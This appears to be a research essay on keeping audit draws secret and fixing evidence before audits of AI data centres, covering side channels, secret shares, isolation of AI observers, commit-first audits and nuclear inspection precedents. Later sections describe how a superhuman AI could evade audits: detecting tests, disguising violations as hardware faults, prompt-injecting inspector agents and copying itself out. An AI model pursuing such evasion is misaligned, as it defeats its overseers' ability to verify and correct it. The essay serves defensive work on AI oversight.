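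The Shannon–Hartley formula limits how fast any of these routes can carry information:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N).

C is the capacity in bits per second, B is the bandwidth (the width of the available frequency range, in hertz), and S/N is the signal power divided by the noise power. When the signal is much weaker than the noise, C is roughly 1.44 × B × S/N, so cutting the signal or raising the noise tenfold cuts the capacity tenfold. To limit a 1 GHz channel to 1,000 bits per second, the noise must be about 1.4 million times as powerful as the signal.

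Metal enclosures weaken the signal. A millimetre of steel is more than enough at the frequency of the memory-chip experiment, but the openings for cables, air and water are weak points. Some existing enclosures reduce the power of radio signals between 100 MHz and 10 GHz by a factor of ten billion, although Cankaya doubts that server racks could easily match that because they have so many openings.

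Jammers raise the noise, and they also help the inspectors' own sensors, because the inspectors know what noise their jammers make and can subtract it. Ordinary radios have removed all but about one part in 8,000 of their own jamming this way. A smuggler must then keep its signal below the noise at its own receiver, while the inspectors can subtract most of that noise from their sensor's readings.

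Other defences are simpler. Air gaps between racks stop vibrations. Cooling water that falls through the air into a tank can't carry sound across the gap, and grounding the tank removes electrical signals. A plate of tempered glass under each rack shatters if someone drills up from a tunnel.

For a unit of eight racks worth about $32 million, Cankaya estimates that the equipment would cost $35,000 to $150,000, or 0.1% to 0.5% of the racks' value. The estimate doesn't include guards or inspections, and taking apart ten racks to look for hidden devices could destroy tens of millions of dollars of hardware. The estimate is based on three weeks of research, and Cankaya expects that the parties to an agreement would want to build a prototype and attack it before trusting the design.

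### An audit decision is much smaller than an AI model

Cankaya's design is cheap because it tolerates leaks of a few thousand bits per second. At 5,000 bits per second, smuggling out an AI model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years. But revealing whether site 3 will be audited this week takes at most one bit, which a channel of 1,000 bits per second can carry in a millisecond. Revealing which of ten sites was drawn takes 3.3 bits, or about 3 milliseconds on the same channel.

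Suppose the inspector makes its draw an hour before the audit and wants to leak at most 0.01 bits in that time. The capacity of all the routes together must then stay below

0.01 / 3,600 ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁶ bits per second,

which is several hundred million times stricter than 1,000 bits per second. Nor is 0.01 bits an unreasonably cautious target. A yes-or-no signal with that capacity is right 56% of the time, and with a penalty of 9 the inspector would have to audit each site in 12.3% of weeks instead of 10%. An average this low could also hide the kind of rare trace that gives everything away.

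For a radio channel 1 GHz wide, the signal would have to be about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ times as powerful as the noise. Even if the enclosure weakens the signal ten-billion-fold, the noise outside would need to be about 50,000 times as powerful as the original signal inside. A strong jammer might achieve this, because stray emissions from a computer are weak.

Slow channels are a harder problem. The survey sets aside magnetic fields and heat because they carry too little data to matter for smuggling a model. In one experiment it cites, software varied the load on a processor to send 40 bits per second magnetically out of a metal cage, over 1.5 m. At that rate, sending the draw would take less than a tenth of a second. Magnetic fields below about 200 Hz can pass through a centimetre of copper, so thicker walls are a poor remedy.

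The inspector also loses one of the survey's main advantages, which is that a smuggler has to transmit and fails if inspectors catch it once. An observer outside the inspector's office only has to listen, which may produce nothing a sensor could detect. Searching the office for planted microphones would still help.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a later paper by Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), reaches a similar conclusion about single bits. It designs a gateway for all traffic between a data centre and the outside world, and calls it "likely futile" to try to stop every last bit from escaping. One route the gateway can't fully close is hardware failure. A centre with 200,000 chips would have about 96 failures a day, and each could leak 13 bits through the point at which the failed answer breaks off. The total of about a thousand bits a day is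 too little to steal a model, but a single faked failure could carry almost four times the information needed to reveal an inspector's draw.

### Capacity assumes a willing sender

A good objection to the one-bit calculation is that capacity is the most information a sender could get through a channel using the best possible code. The rates in the survey come from devices built or programmed to transmit, while the inspector is trying not to. If it behaves the same way after drawing a 3 as after drawing a 7, even an open window with a capacity of millions of bits per second carries no information about the draw.

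The calculation therefore shows that walls alone can't guarantee secrecy, but it doesn't show that the inspector will leak.

People can also leak information unintentionally, as the designers of AI chatbots did when they let the timing of encrypted messages reveal the topic. An inspector can't be sure that it behaves the same way after every draw, so it still needs the walls. It can also shorten the wait between the draw and the audit. If the wait is a minute instead of an hour, information can leak 60 times as fast without increasing the total leaked.

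### Looking the same every week

Chip designers use *hiding* to mean evening out or randomising what a device emits, for example by adding dummy operations. An inspector can even out its own behaviour by packing the instruments for all ten sites, pulling all ten files and sending the van on the same round every Monday, whether or not it will audit anyone. Similarly, Cankaya and colleagues' gateway holds every data packet for release on a fixed schedule, so that the packets' timing reveals much less.

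According to *Make Shuffling Great Again* (2025), a paper on protecting neural networks from side-channel attacks, attackers can generally overcome hiding by taking enough measurements. Averaging reveals the small differences that remain. The inspector is less exposed to this than a chip, because a chip may use the same secret key millions of times, while the inspector makes a new draw every week. The main drawback is that the inspector must prepare for ten audits to carry out one.

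### Keeping people ignorant of the draw

Clever Hans's questioners gave nothing away when they didn't know the answer, and blinding the inspector's staff works on the same principle. Medical researchers have long kept random draws secret. In a clinical trial, a draw decides which treatment each patient gets, and doctors who can foresee it may use it to choose whom to enrol. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for planning trials, therefore says that the draw must be unpredictable and stay concealed until nobody can reverse the assignment.

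Many clinical trials have put treatment assignments in sealed envelopes, but the envelopes don't always keep them hidden. *Planning a clinical research study* describes a trial in which junior hospital doctors held the envelopes up to a bright light to read the assignments, because they wanted to avoid bothering their seniors late at night with the more complicated of the two treatments.

*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting trials, gives examples of better methods. In some trials, researchers put aluminium foil inside the envelopes or use identical opaque containers. In others, a central computer assigns the treatments. In one trial, staff elsewhere prepared coded syringes of either a drug or a placebo and sent them to the operating room immediately before use. An inspector could likewise have a sealed crate packed for every site by someone who doesn't know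 which one the inspector will open.

Researchers have sometimes detected a leak from its effects. *Subversion of allocation concealment in a randomised controlled trial* describes a surgical trial of a new procedure that was likely to need a longer anaesthetic, so doctors probably considered it less suitable for older, frailer patients. The researchers discovered that someone had subverted the random allocation when they compared the ages of the two groups. An inspector could similarly compare its audit findings with evidence that the company can't tidy up in advance, such as its suppliers' records. But the researchers warn that this test works only when the subversion is fairly large, so a superhuman observer might escape notice by using its knowledge sparingly.

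People who know an assignment can be influenced by it even when they mean to be fair. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a review that combined many earlier analyses, found signs that trials overestimate the benefits of treatment when the people who assess the results know who received it. Most of this evidence has low certainty, and it concerns judgement rather than body language. It still suggests that telling people to behave normally is a poor substitute for keeping them unaware of the assignment.

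Blinding the staff still leaves whoever made the draw, who has known the result since Monday.

### Splitting the decision into shares

Five people can choose a site to audit without anyone knowing the choice in advance. Each person, in a different building, picks a random digit from 0 to 9 and keeps it secret. When the audit is due, they add their digits, and the last digit of the sum is the number of the site to audit, with 0 standing for site 10. If the digits are 4, 9, 0, 2 and 8, the sum is 23 and the inspector audits site 3. Anyone who knows only four of the digits still considers all ten sites equally likely.

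Cryptographers call the pieces *shares* and the method *masking*. Faust and colleagues use masking to protect the bits in a circuit. Its advantage over hiding is that partial leaks quickly become less informative when combined.

The mathematics is simplest when the choice is only between sites 3 and 7. Each person tosses a coin, and an odd number of heads means site 3. Suppose the observer's traces let it guess each coin correctly with probability (1 + δ)/2, where δ is its advantage over blind guessing. With two coins, it gets the final answer right if both of its guesses are right or both are wrong, which has probability

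[(1 + δ)/2]² + [(1 − δ)/2]² = (1 + δ²)/2.

Each additional coin multiplies the observer's advantage by δ, so with n coins the observer guesses correctly with probability (1 + δⁿ)/2. If δ is 0.1, five coins reduce the advantage to 10⁻⁵.

| Number of shares | Success if δ = 0.1 | Success if δ = 0.5 | Success if δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 75% | 95% |
| 2 | 50.5% | 62.5% | 90.5% |
| 3 | 50.05% | 56.3% | 86.5% |
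| 5 | 50.0005% | 51.6% | 79.5% |
| 10 | 50.000000005% | 50.05% | 67.4% |

Splitting therefore works best on leaks that are already weak. If the observer can read each share with an advantage of 0.9, the inspector needs 44 shares to bring the advantage below 0.01.

A more intelligent observer can't beat this formula's success rate by finding a better way to combine its traces. *Maximal Leakage of Masked Implementations Using Mrs. Gerber's Lemma for Min-Entropy* (Béguinot, Liu and colleagues, 2023) cites a theorem that gives exactly this rate for the best possible attack on a single bit. The paper also proves a looser limit for secrets with more possible values, such as a digit from 0 to 9. This limit also shrinks with every added share when the leaks are small enough.

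Shares also protect against rare traces that reveal a coin completely. If the observer learns one of five coins for certain, its advantage rises only from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴. If each coin has an independent 1% chance of becoming known, the observer has a one in ten billion chance of learning all five.

### When the shares don't stay apart

All these figures assume that each share leaks independently of the others. *Rosita++* (2021), which describes a tool for removing leaks from cryptographic software, notes that physical effects in real chips can break this assumption. For example, when one share overwrites another in the same part of a processor, the processor's power use can depend on both shares at once.

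A recent attack on a widely sold chip shows what can happen when designers reuse shares. In July 2025, Raspberry Pi challenged the public to extract a secret encryption key from its RP2350 chip by side-channel analysis. The software splits its data into three shares, but reuses the third share across a whole block instead of choosing a fresh one for each part. The challenge was still unsolved more than a year later. Tattikota and Immler (2026), in *Side-Channel Analysis of the RP2350 Challenge 2*, then recovered every byte of a test key by measuring the chip's power use. This typically took about 1.1 million measurements, or roughly five hours on their equipment. They think the reused share probably caused some of the leakage.

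The five people with coins could make similar mistakes. They might record their results on computers with a common power supply, or send the results through the same messenger. One microphone at a lunch they all attend could pick up every share. A superhuman observer would presumably look for such connections before trying to read any single share.

Even perfectly separate shares protect the decision only until someone combines them, which must happen before the inspector can act. From then on, the whole decision exists in one place and can leak as before. The inspector also has to prepare for all ten sites, because nobody knows which one will be audited until the shares are combined.

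The best plan is therefore to combine the shares as late as possible. If the van carries equipment for every site and waits at a depot ten minutes from each, the five people can phone in their digits just before it leaves. The observer then has ten minutes, rather than a week, to use a leak.

### Isolating the observer instead

If the observer is an AI system, it might be easier to isolate the observer than the inspector. Dalrymple (2022) argues in *Side-channels* that information is much easier to keep out of a computation than to keep in. Someone outside a computer can study it with a clock, a microphone or a magnetic sensor, but a program inside has none of these unless someone provides them.

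The argument relies on the program being deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same inputs, wherever and whenever it runs. If none of those inputs depends on the inspector's draw, the output can't depend on it either, however intelligent the program is. Dalrymple proposes withholding clocks, networks and sources of randomness, and using error-correcting memory.

One commenter objected that rounding errors can reveal how many processors share the work, which helps a program guess what kind of computer it runs on. Dalrymple replied that the basic features of computer arithmetic are natural enough that alien computers might share them, but the commenter maintained that many small details would add up. This dispute hardly matters for hiding an audit decision, because the type of computer doesn't depend on what the inspector decides.

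Timing is a more serious worry. Spectre, a family of attacks on processors, has let programs confined to a web page read data they weren't supposed to reach. Dalrymple replied that such attacks need a clock or something else that behaves unpredictably, and a deterministic system provides neither. A commenter then suggested that a program could build a crude clock from a flaw called Rowhammer, in which writing to one row of memory many times can flip bits in a neighbouring row. The number of writes needed for a flip might reveal how long some other operation took. The commenter claimed only that something like this might work, not that this trick would.

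When an inspector in the server hall copies a machine's memory, the copying may slow the machine down, and a program with even a crude clock of this kind might then detect that an audit has begun.

Hardware faults are another possible way for information about the decision to reach the observer, since cosmic rays and heat sometimes flip bits. Dalrymple cites a US government study that found between 0.2 and 20 memory faults per billion device-hours in large computing clusters. Training GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, took perhaps 1 to 3 million device-hours. At the highest of these figures, a training run that size would have 0.06 faults on average, or about one fault in every 17 runs. A run a thousand times as long might have 60, but faults caused by cosmic rays would reveal nothing about the decision, because the rays strike regardless of which number the inspector has drawn. Faults caused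 by heat could reveal something if the inspector's own equipment warms the room.

Large AI systems run on many processors at once, and small differences in timing between them can change the results. Dalrymple thought that developers could remove this variation with no noticeable loss of speed if they cared to. Later evidence supports him, at least for running models. Cankaya and colleagues report that many fast systems already give bit-for-bit identical results on the same hardware with the same settings. They add that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has released software that keeps a leading model's results reproducible, supposedly with little loss of speed.

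The main drawback of isolation is that it limits the system's inputs. Dalrymple makes the claim only for AI systems with a narrow task and carefully chosen data, such as one that learns Go by playing against itself. A system that runs ten sites needs orders, sensor readings and staff diaries, any of which could reveal the inspector's van. The company could limit the system to data from before Monday's draw, which can't depend on the result, but then the system couldn't respond to anything that happened during the week.

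The company must also agree to the isolation, or the inspector must be able to enforce it. This is most realistic when a developer audits its own AI model. But a model in a safety test can often detect the test from the text it receives, and a deterministic computer doesn't make that text more convincing.

### Who builds the isolation?

The physical calculations assume that the inspector controls its equipment. If the observer gains control of the inspector's computer, the reply that the inspector isn't trying to transmit no longer holds. Software could vary the processor's power use to send 1,000 bits per second down the power cable, the rate given in the survey's table, and reveal the draw in about 3 milliseconds.

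AI systems can now break into networks with strong security. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports a test of two OpenAI models on a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models compromised the network in every run they completed, without human help. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

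An inspector can disconnect its computer from every network, a case this test didn't cover. But AI may have helped write the computer's software and make its chips. Cankaya and colleagues cite a review of ways to check chips for tampering during design and manufacture, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Owners can't repair such tampering once the chips are in use.

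The gateway is designed to work without a processor that both sides trust. Passive splitters copy the light in the optical fibres, so each side can check what the other side's devices are sending. An inspector could use the same method to check its own equipment's data cables, but a splitter on a fibre wouldn't reveal a signal in the power supply.

Splitting the decision into shares helps if the devices holding them have independent designs, because the observer then has to compromise every device. If the same AI system wrote the software for all five devices, one hidden flaw could expose every share at once, and adding shares would no longer reduce the observer's advantage.

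The inspector can make the draw without computers. Five people can roll ten-sided dice in separate rooms and seal the results in foil-lined envelopes. Electronics are harder to avoid in the jammers and sensors that guard those rooms and in the instruments that the inspector takes to site 3.

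## Does leakage matter if the evidence is fixed before the audit is chosen?

An inspector has much less to hide if the company can no longer change its records by the time the inspector rolls the dice. This is the idea behind a commit-first audit, which has five steps:

1. **Record.** The company logs what it does at every site.
2. **Commit.** It sends the inspector a commitment to each record, which fixes the record without revealing it.
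3. **Draw.** The inspector picks a random sample of the records.
4. **Open.** The company hands over the sampled records, and the inspector confirms that they match the commitments.
5. **Check.** The inspector compares the records with other evidence, such as the machines on the floor, to see whether they are true.

A commitment is usually made with a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of, say, 256 bits. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string. The company adds a random number to each file, hashes it, and sends the inspector the string while keeping the file. Without the random number, the inspector could guess a short entry, hash the guess and see whether the strings match.

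Suppose the company commits to 10,000 records, 100 of them false, and the inspector then rolls dice to pick 300 at random. The chance that all 300 are true is about 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5%, so the inspector catches at least one false record about 95% of the time. That figure stays the same even if the company watches the dice and learns the whole sample after committing. If the company had known the sample before committing, it would have put all its false records among the other 9,700, and the inspector would have caught none.

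The chance of finding a false record depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the total number of records, as long as the sample is a small fraction of them.

| Records sampled | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% |

A violation that needs only one false record is much harder to catch. A sample of 300 from 10,000 includes that record 3% of the time, so the penalty would have to be more than 32 times the gain to deter the company. With a penalty of 9 and a gain of 1, the sample deters only violations that need at least four false records.

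### Can the coins be public?

Computer scientists studied a similar question in the 1980s. In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a much weaker verifier that a mathematical statement is true. The verifier tosses coins to choose its questions.

Suppose the prover claims that two networks are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the networks, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it picked. If the networks differ, the prover can always tell. If they are the same, the shuffled copy carries no information about the coin, and the prover is right half the time. After 20 rounds, a false claim has about a one in a million chance of passing. But if the coin tosses leak, the prover can answer correctly every time, even when its claim is false.

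Goldwasser and Sipser proved in 1986 that any interactive proof with secret coins can be converted into one where the prover sees every toss as soon as the verifier makes it. The conversion adds a couple of messages. In the public version for the two networks, the prover shows that they differ by showing that the set of all their shuffled copies is large. If the networks have no symmetries, this set is twice as large when they differ as when they are the same. The verifier publicly draws a random test that few networks pass, and the prover has to produce a shuffled copy that passes. The prover succeeds more often when the networks differ, because it has twice as many copies to choose from.

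The converted proof works because the prover learns each toss only after it has sent its previous message, which is the same order as in a commit-first audit. The result holds against a prover of any intelligence, so it strongly supports the idea that an inspector can manage without secrets. However, it covers mathematical statements, where the messages are all the evidence, so it doesn't help an inspector find a machine that the company never mentioned.

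Since 2017, election officials in Colorado have fixed the evidence before choosing what to audit when they check machine counts against paper ballots. Each county first files a list of its ballots and the machine's reading of each one. Officials then roll ten-sided dice at a public meeting to produce a 20-digit number, and a published program uses it to generate a list of ballots to pull. Anyone who tampered with the count can see that list too. They could still exploit it by breaking into the storeroom and swapping those ballots, so the counties also have to guard the paper.

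### Uranium cylinders and a mailbox

Nuclear inspectors developed a physical version of this audit long before anyone proposed inspecting AI data centres. Researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory suggested it in 1984 for a uranium enrichment plant in Ohio. *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections* (Boyer, Gordon and Jo, 2006) extended it to catch secret production.

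Every day, the operator declares the status of its plant in a "mailbox", such as a tamper-resistant computer. Uranium arrives and leaves in large cylinders, and the operator agrees to keep each one on site for a fixed period before using or shipping it. IAEA inspectors visit at random times and at short notice, open the mailbox, and weigh, scan and sample the cylinders to check them against the declarations.

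The IAEA wants at least a 50% chance of detecting, within a year, that an operator has diverted low-enriched uranium containing 75 kg of uranium-235. Boyer and colleagues worked out four schedules that achieve this at a medium-sized plant.

| Inspections a year | Days the operator holds each cylinder |
|---|---|
| 6 | 32 |
| 10 | 20 |
| 14 | 14 |
| 18 | 11 |

In every row, the two numbers multiply to nearly 200 days, so the inspectors get a chance to see a little over half of the year's cylinders. Boyer and colleagues recommend 10 to 14 inspections, because operators dislike long holding times and the IAEA dislikes extra trips.

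The holding time also determines how early the operator must get leaked information for it to be useful. Suppose the holding time is 14 days. The operator makes a false declaration on Monday and learns on Thursday that inspectors will arrive on Friday. It can't change the declaration, and the cylinder must stay in the yard, although the operator might have time to refill it. To be safe, the operator needed to know on Monday that nobody would come for two weeks. That information doesn't exist on Monday if the inspectors roll dice each morning to decide whether to go, but if they draw up the whole year's calendar in January, an operator who reads it can time every false declaration.

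An operator could also enrich uranium without declaring it, leaving no mailbox entry for it to check. Inspectors then have to find the extra cylinders while the cylinders are still connected to the centrifuges. Under the existing rules for centrifuge halls, operators had up to two hours to let inspectors in, long enough to disconnect a cylinder. Boyer and colleagues therefore proposed cameras at the connection points, which the IAEA could switch on when it announced the inspection.

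In their example, the operator hides a fifth of the plant's capacity and needs 19 days to produce the 75 kg. It knows that inspectors will be present for the two-week annual inventory, so it avoids those days and has 351 others to choose from. With r random inspections a year, the chance that at least one falls on a day when the undeclared cylinders are present is

1 − (1 − 19/351)ʳ,

which passes 50% at 13 inspections. Speed helps the operator. If it could hide two-fifths of the capacity, it would need only 10 days, and the IAEA would need 24 inspections.

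This calculation assumes that the operator can't foresee the inspections. An operator who learned of each one a day early could disconnect the cylinders before the cameras came on, and random visits would catch nothing. Boyer and colleagues also consider running the cameras all the time, which makes surprise less important.

Parts of the scheme are in use today. The IAEA's 2022 glossary of safeguards terms describes short-notice random inspections at plants that make nuclear fuel, based on mailbox declarations that operators submit in near real time. The IAEA may also use such inspections at other types of plant. Some of its systems automatically match an operator's declarations with readings from the IAEA's own sensors, and notify the operator when it may take an irreversible step, such as welding a canister of spent fuel shut. But surprise inspections are still the exception. The standard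 agreement gives states at least 24 hours' notice of routine inspections where there is plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week elsewhere, though the IAEA may carry out some routine inspections unannounced.

### Committing to everything a data centre does

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper, proposes a commit-first audit for AI data centres under an agreement between rival states. *If you can't trust then verify*, which describes the design in simpler terms, stresses that many parts of it need extensive work.

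Devices called network taps copy all data passing between a group of AI servers and the outside world, hash it in small batches, and send the inspectors only the hashes. The taps are deliberately simple, with no software to attack, and can't match data to individual users' requests. The servers' owner stores the data, recomputes the hashes to check that the taps send nothing else, and keeps a list of what each stretch of data contains.

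At any later date, the inspectors can send a random selection of hashes back through a one-way link. The owner must then supply the matching data for review inside the data centre, on equipment whose only data connections to the outside are a few controlled links. At least three computers from different suppliers do the same work, including one the owner trusts, one the inspectors trust and one from a third party. They reassemble the user's request, run the AI model again to see whether it gives the recorded answer, and screen the result for forbidden uses.

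Nothing leaves the review until the computers agree. Both sides then see a minimal result, such as the list of hashes that passed. The owner fails the audit outright if it can't produce the data for a hash or produces data that doesn't match. If the model gives a different answer when rerun, the two sides investigate, because the cause might be a technical fault.

The air gap is meant to protect the owner's secrets, not the inspectors' choice of records. The reviewing computers handle trade secrets and customers' messages, so Cankaya warns that even a few leaked bits could matter. The review equipment may fill only three racks, so it would be much easier to guard than a whole data centre.

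Cryptography might eventually replace the review room. With a zero-knowledge proof, the owner can show that a computation was correct without revealing the data. Such proofs are slow, but random sampling needs few of them. Cankaya estimates that for a fleet of 200,000 AI chips running a fairly small model, 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day, enough to check one request in 1.6 million. If all of them passed, the inspectors could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the fleet's requests broke the rules. For a model 100 times larger, the same guarantee would take about 1,000 chips.

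*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a related system. The system also records commitments to all traffic and challenges random outputs afterwards, but it measures how well a permitted computation predicts each output rather than requiring an exact match. The better the prediction, the less smuggled information the output can contain.

### A superhuman AI instead of a rival state

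In a commit-first audit, a superhuman AI has no test to recognise, because the inspectors examine what it did in ordinary use before anyone chose the sample. Rerunning the model doesn't give it a second chance to behave well, because the same inputs and settings produce the same answer.

The design is less suited to deterring an AI than a state. Cankaya assumes a covert adversary, which cheats only if it expects to stay hidden. A state might hold back because it fears for the agreement and its reputation. An AI that needs to succeed only once, for example by copying itself to an outside computer, may not care if inspectors find out a week later. A commit-first audit finds violations after they happen, so it can deter them but can't stop one in progress.

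A superhuman AI might also be better than a state at producing excuses. When a hash doesn't match, the cause could be cheating or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem and wants both sides to learn the system's typical faults in advance and agree on how to investigate them. An AI that also knew those faults could try to make its violations look like one of them.

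The audited AI could also attack the review itself. Cankaya expects AI systems called inspector agents to read many of the records. The audited AI will have written much of the text in those records, and it could include passages designed to manipulate the reader (prompt injection). The air gap limits what a manipulated inspector agent can send out, but a false "no problem found" is short enough to get through. Reviewers with different designs would help, because the AI would have to fool all of them.

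Inspectors can re-examine old records with newer software, so the AI would have to write text that also fools reviewers nobody has built yet. It can't revise that text later, because the hashes have fixed it. This protection depends on the reviewers improving, and it is much weaker if the audited AI stays far ahead of every reviewer.

Rival states can each build computers they trust, but people auditing a superhuman AI may have only computers built with the help of AI.

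### Which side needs which guarantee?

A commitment scheme has two properties. *Binding* means that the party that commits can't change the value later, and *hiding* means that the other party can't read it before it is revealed. Each property can be unconditional, meaning that it holds against unlimited computing power, or can depend on a limit to the computing power of the party it restricts.

No commitment scheme that works purely by exchanging messages can both hide the committed value from an observer with unlimited computing power and prevent a committer with unlimited computing power from changing it. If the commitment reveals nothing to such an observer, it must be consistent with a 3 as well as a 7. There is then a way to open it as either number, and a committer with unlimited computing power could find it. The designer has to choose which party to guard against unconditionally,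 and in an audit the superhuman party is always the company.

The company's commitments to its records need the strongest possible binding. Their hiding matters less, because it protects the company from an inspector weaker than itself.

When the inspector makes a commitment, the needs are reversed. The inspector may have to commit because the company suspects it of deliberately picking the most secret projects and claiming the choice was random. To address this suspicion, the two can choose a site together. The inspector commits to a number from 1 to 10, the company names its own number, and the inspector then reveals the committed one. The last digit of the sum determines the site, as with the five people's secret digits. If the company could read the inspector's number early, it would choose a number that made the sum select a harmless site.

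Unconditional hiding is easy to achieve. In a toy version of a scheme that the cryptographer Torben Pedersen published in 1991, the inspector hides its number m by picking a secret random number r from 0 to 10 and publishing the remainder when 2ᵐ × 3ʳ is divided by 23. If m is 3 and r is 5, the remainder is 12. It is also 12 if m is 7 and r is 10, and each of the other eight possible values of m has exactly one r that gives 12. The company therefore can't learn anything about m from the published number, however intelligent it is.

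An inspector that chose 3 could later announce that r was 10 and claim to have chosen 7. Real versions use numbers hundreds of digits long, and nobody knows how to find a second r for numbers that size in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. A large quantum computer could do it, but the inspector doesn't have one.

Hashes can't bind the company unconditionally. There are far more possible files than 256-bit hashes, so different files must share the same hash, and the only protection is that such files are hard to find. If the company found two files with the same hash, one incriminating and one innocent, it could send the incriminating one past a network tap and produce the innocent one when the inspectors asked.

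The tap can make this harder by adding a fresh random number to each batch after the data has passed, so that the company can't prepare matching pairs in advance. The company then has to match an existing hash, which takes about 2²⁵⁶ attempts by brute force, compared with about 2¹²⁸ to find any matching pair. The tap can also apply two unrelated hash functions, so that the company has to defeat both with the same pair of files.

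The inspector can avoid relying on hashes by keeping a full copy of the records, which an outsider could not alter, however intelligent. The copy could sit in a vault inside the data centre, guarded by both sides, so that no secrets leave the building. This costs more than storing hashes, and it requires trusting the guards to protect the copy instead of relying on a mathematical assumption about the hashes.

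### How safe are the cryptographic assumptions?

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems overturned some long-standing beliefs about hard problems, so it is reasonable to ask whether they might also overturn beliefs about hash functions. One belief they overturned was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which two computer scientists proposed in 1999. It concerns puzzles in which many switches must be set to satisfy a long list of rules, each involving three switches. The hypothesis was that the time needed to solve the hardest of these puzzles always grows exponentially with the number of switches.

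OpenAI and Anthropic announced on October 26 that their models had refuted the ETH conjecture, according to *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026). Anthropic's method is faster than brute force only for puzzles with more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ switches. An attack on a common hash function would need only roughly 100,000 switches when rewritten as a puzzle of this type, so the method is no use for such an attack.

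In November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for attacking cryptography based on structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Several new US encryption and signature standards depend on these lattices. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of outside cryptographers found that breaking even the smallest versions of two of the standards with the algorithm would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, vastly more than older attacks need. The panel expects the attack to improve. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the advantage appears only for structures far larger than those in the standards.

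Neither result is an attack on hash functions, which don't use lattices. The lattice attack could still matter indirectly, because the taps in Cankaya's design sign their hashes to prove where they came from. If the signatures used a lattice standard and the company learned to forge them, it could replace the real hashes with its own. Signature schemes that rely only on hash functions already exist and would remove the dependence on lattices.

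In December, US agencies warned in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but they did not name the systems, so outsiders can't be certain that hash functions are unaffected. Experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (Geller, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, 2026).

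Cryptography doesn't have to stay secure for as long in an audit as it does for secret messages. Spies can store an encrypted message today and read it in 20 years if the encryption fails by then. A commitment only has to bind until the company opens it, so if the inspector draws its sample within a week, a method for faking records that the company discovers a year later can't affect that week's audit. Cankaya's system loses some of this advantage because it keeps old records open to challenge. Inspectors would need to commit those records again under a new hash function before anyone broke the old one.

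But a superhuman company that could break a hash function would have good reason to keep that secret. The public record contains only what AI companies have chosen to disclose, so we can't use it to determine what an observer smarter than their models might know. A guarded copy is therefore safer for the few records that matter most.

### Activity that never enters the records

Commitments fix only what someone recorded. A company that keeps a second set of books, or a second data centre, can open every committed record honestly and still be cheating. Cankaya and colleagues' gateway paper does not cover undeclared computers. Finding them takes evidence from outside the company, such as suppliers' sales records, the kind of evidence that exposed Iraq's biological weapons programme.

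Inspectors can do more about unrecorded work on declared machines. Cankaya suggests comparing the chips' capacity with the reported work. Inspectors can also fill a machine's memory with random data, then ask for random pieces of it with a strict deadline. If the machine has moved some of that data elsewhere to make room for other work, it has to fetch the missing pieces. Reading from its own memory takes about 0.1 microseconds, while fetching from another machine takes 1 to 2 microseconds, but nobody has yet shown that inspectors can measure this difference over a data centre's network. The company can know that the test is coming, as long as it can't predict which pieces the inspector will ask for.

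The ten sites also have to commit at the same time. Otherwise, the company could count a machine at site 3 on Monday, drive it to site 7 and count it again on Tuesday. The IAEA calls this "borrowing" and guards against it with simultaneous or short-notice random inspections.

### Predictable draws and lost records

A commit-first audit fails if the company can predict the sample when it commits. Suppose the inspector calculates the sample from the commitments instead of rolling dice, for instance by hashing all 10,000 strings together. The company can make the same calculation before it sends anything. About one sample in 21 misses all 100 false records, so the company can keep changing the random number in one record until it gets such a sample. This takes 21 attempts on average, which a computer can finish in well under a second. The inspector can prevent this by rolling dice after the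 commitments arrive, provided both sides can prove when the commitments arrived.

The company can also claim that a fault destroyed the sampled records that would incriminate it. If the inspector excuses the loss of 1% of records, the company can "lose" the three false ones that a sample of 300 contains on average, and the losses will look normal. Cankaya's system therefore treats missing data as a failed audit. An honest company can protect itself by keeping three copies of each record in separate places. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of loss, the company will lose all three copies of about one record in a million.

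### Who inspects the recorders?

The taps, sensors and seals that produce the evidence also need to be inspected. Cankaya would continuously monitor who enters a data centre and which devices they touch, and would check components at random, such as the glass splitters in the optical cables. Someone has to decide which splitter to examine, then travel to the site with a microscope. Leakage therefore still matters, because a company that learns of this decision in time could replace a rigged splitter with a genuine one.

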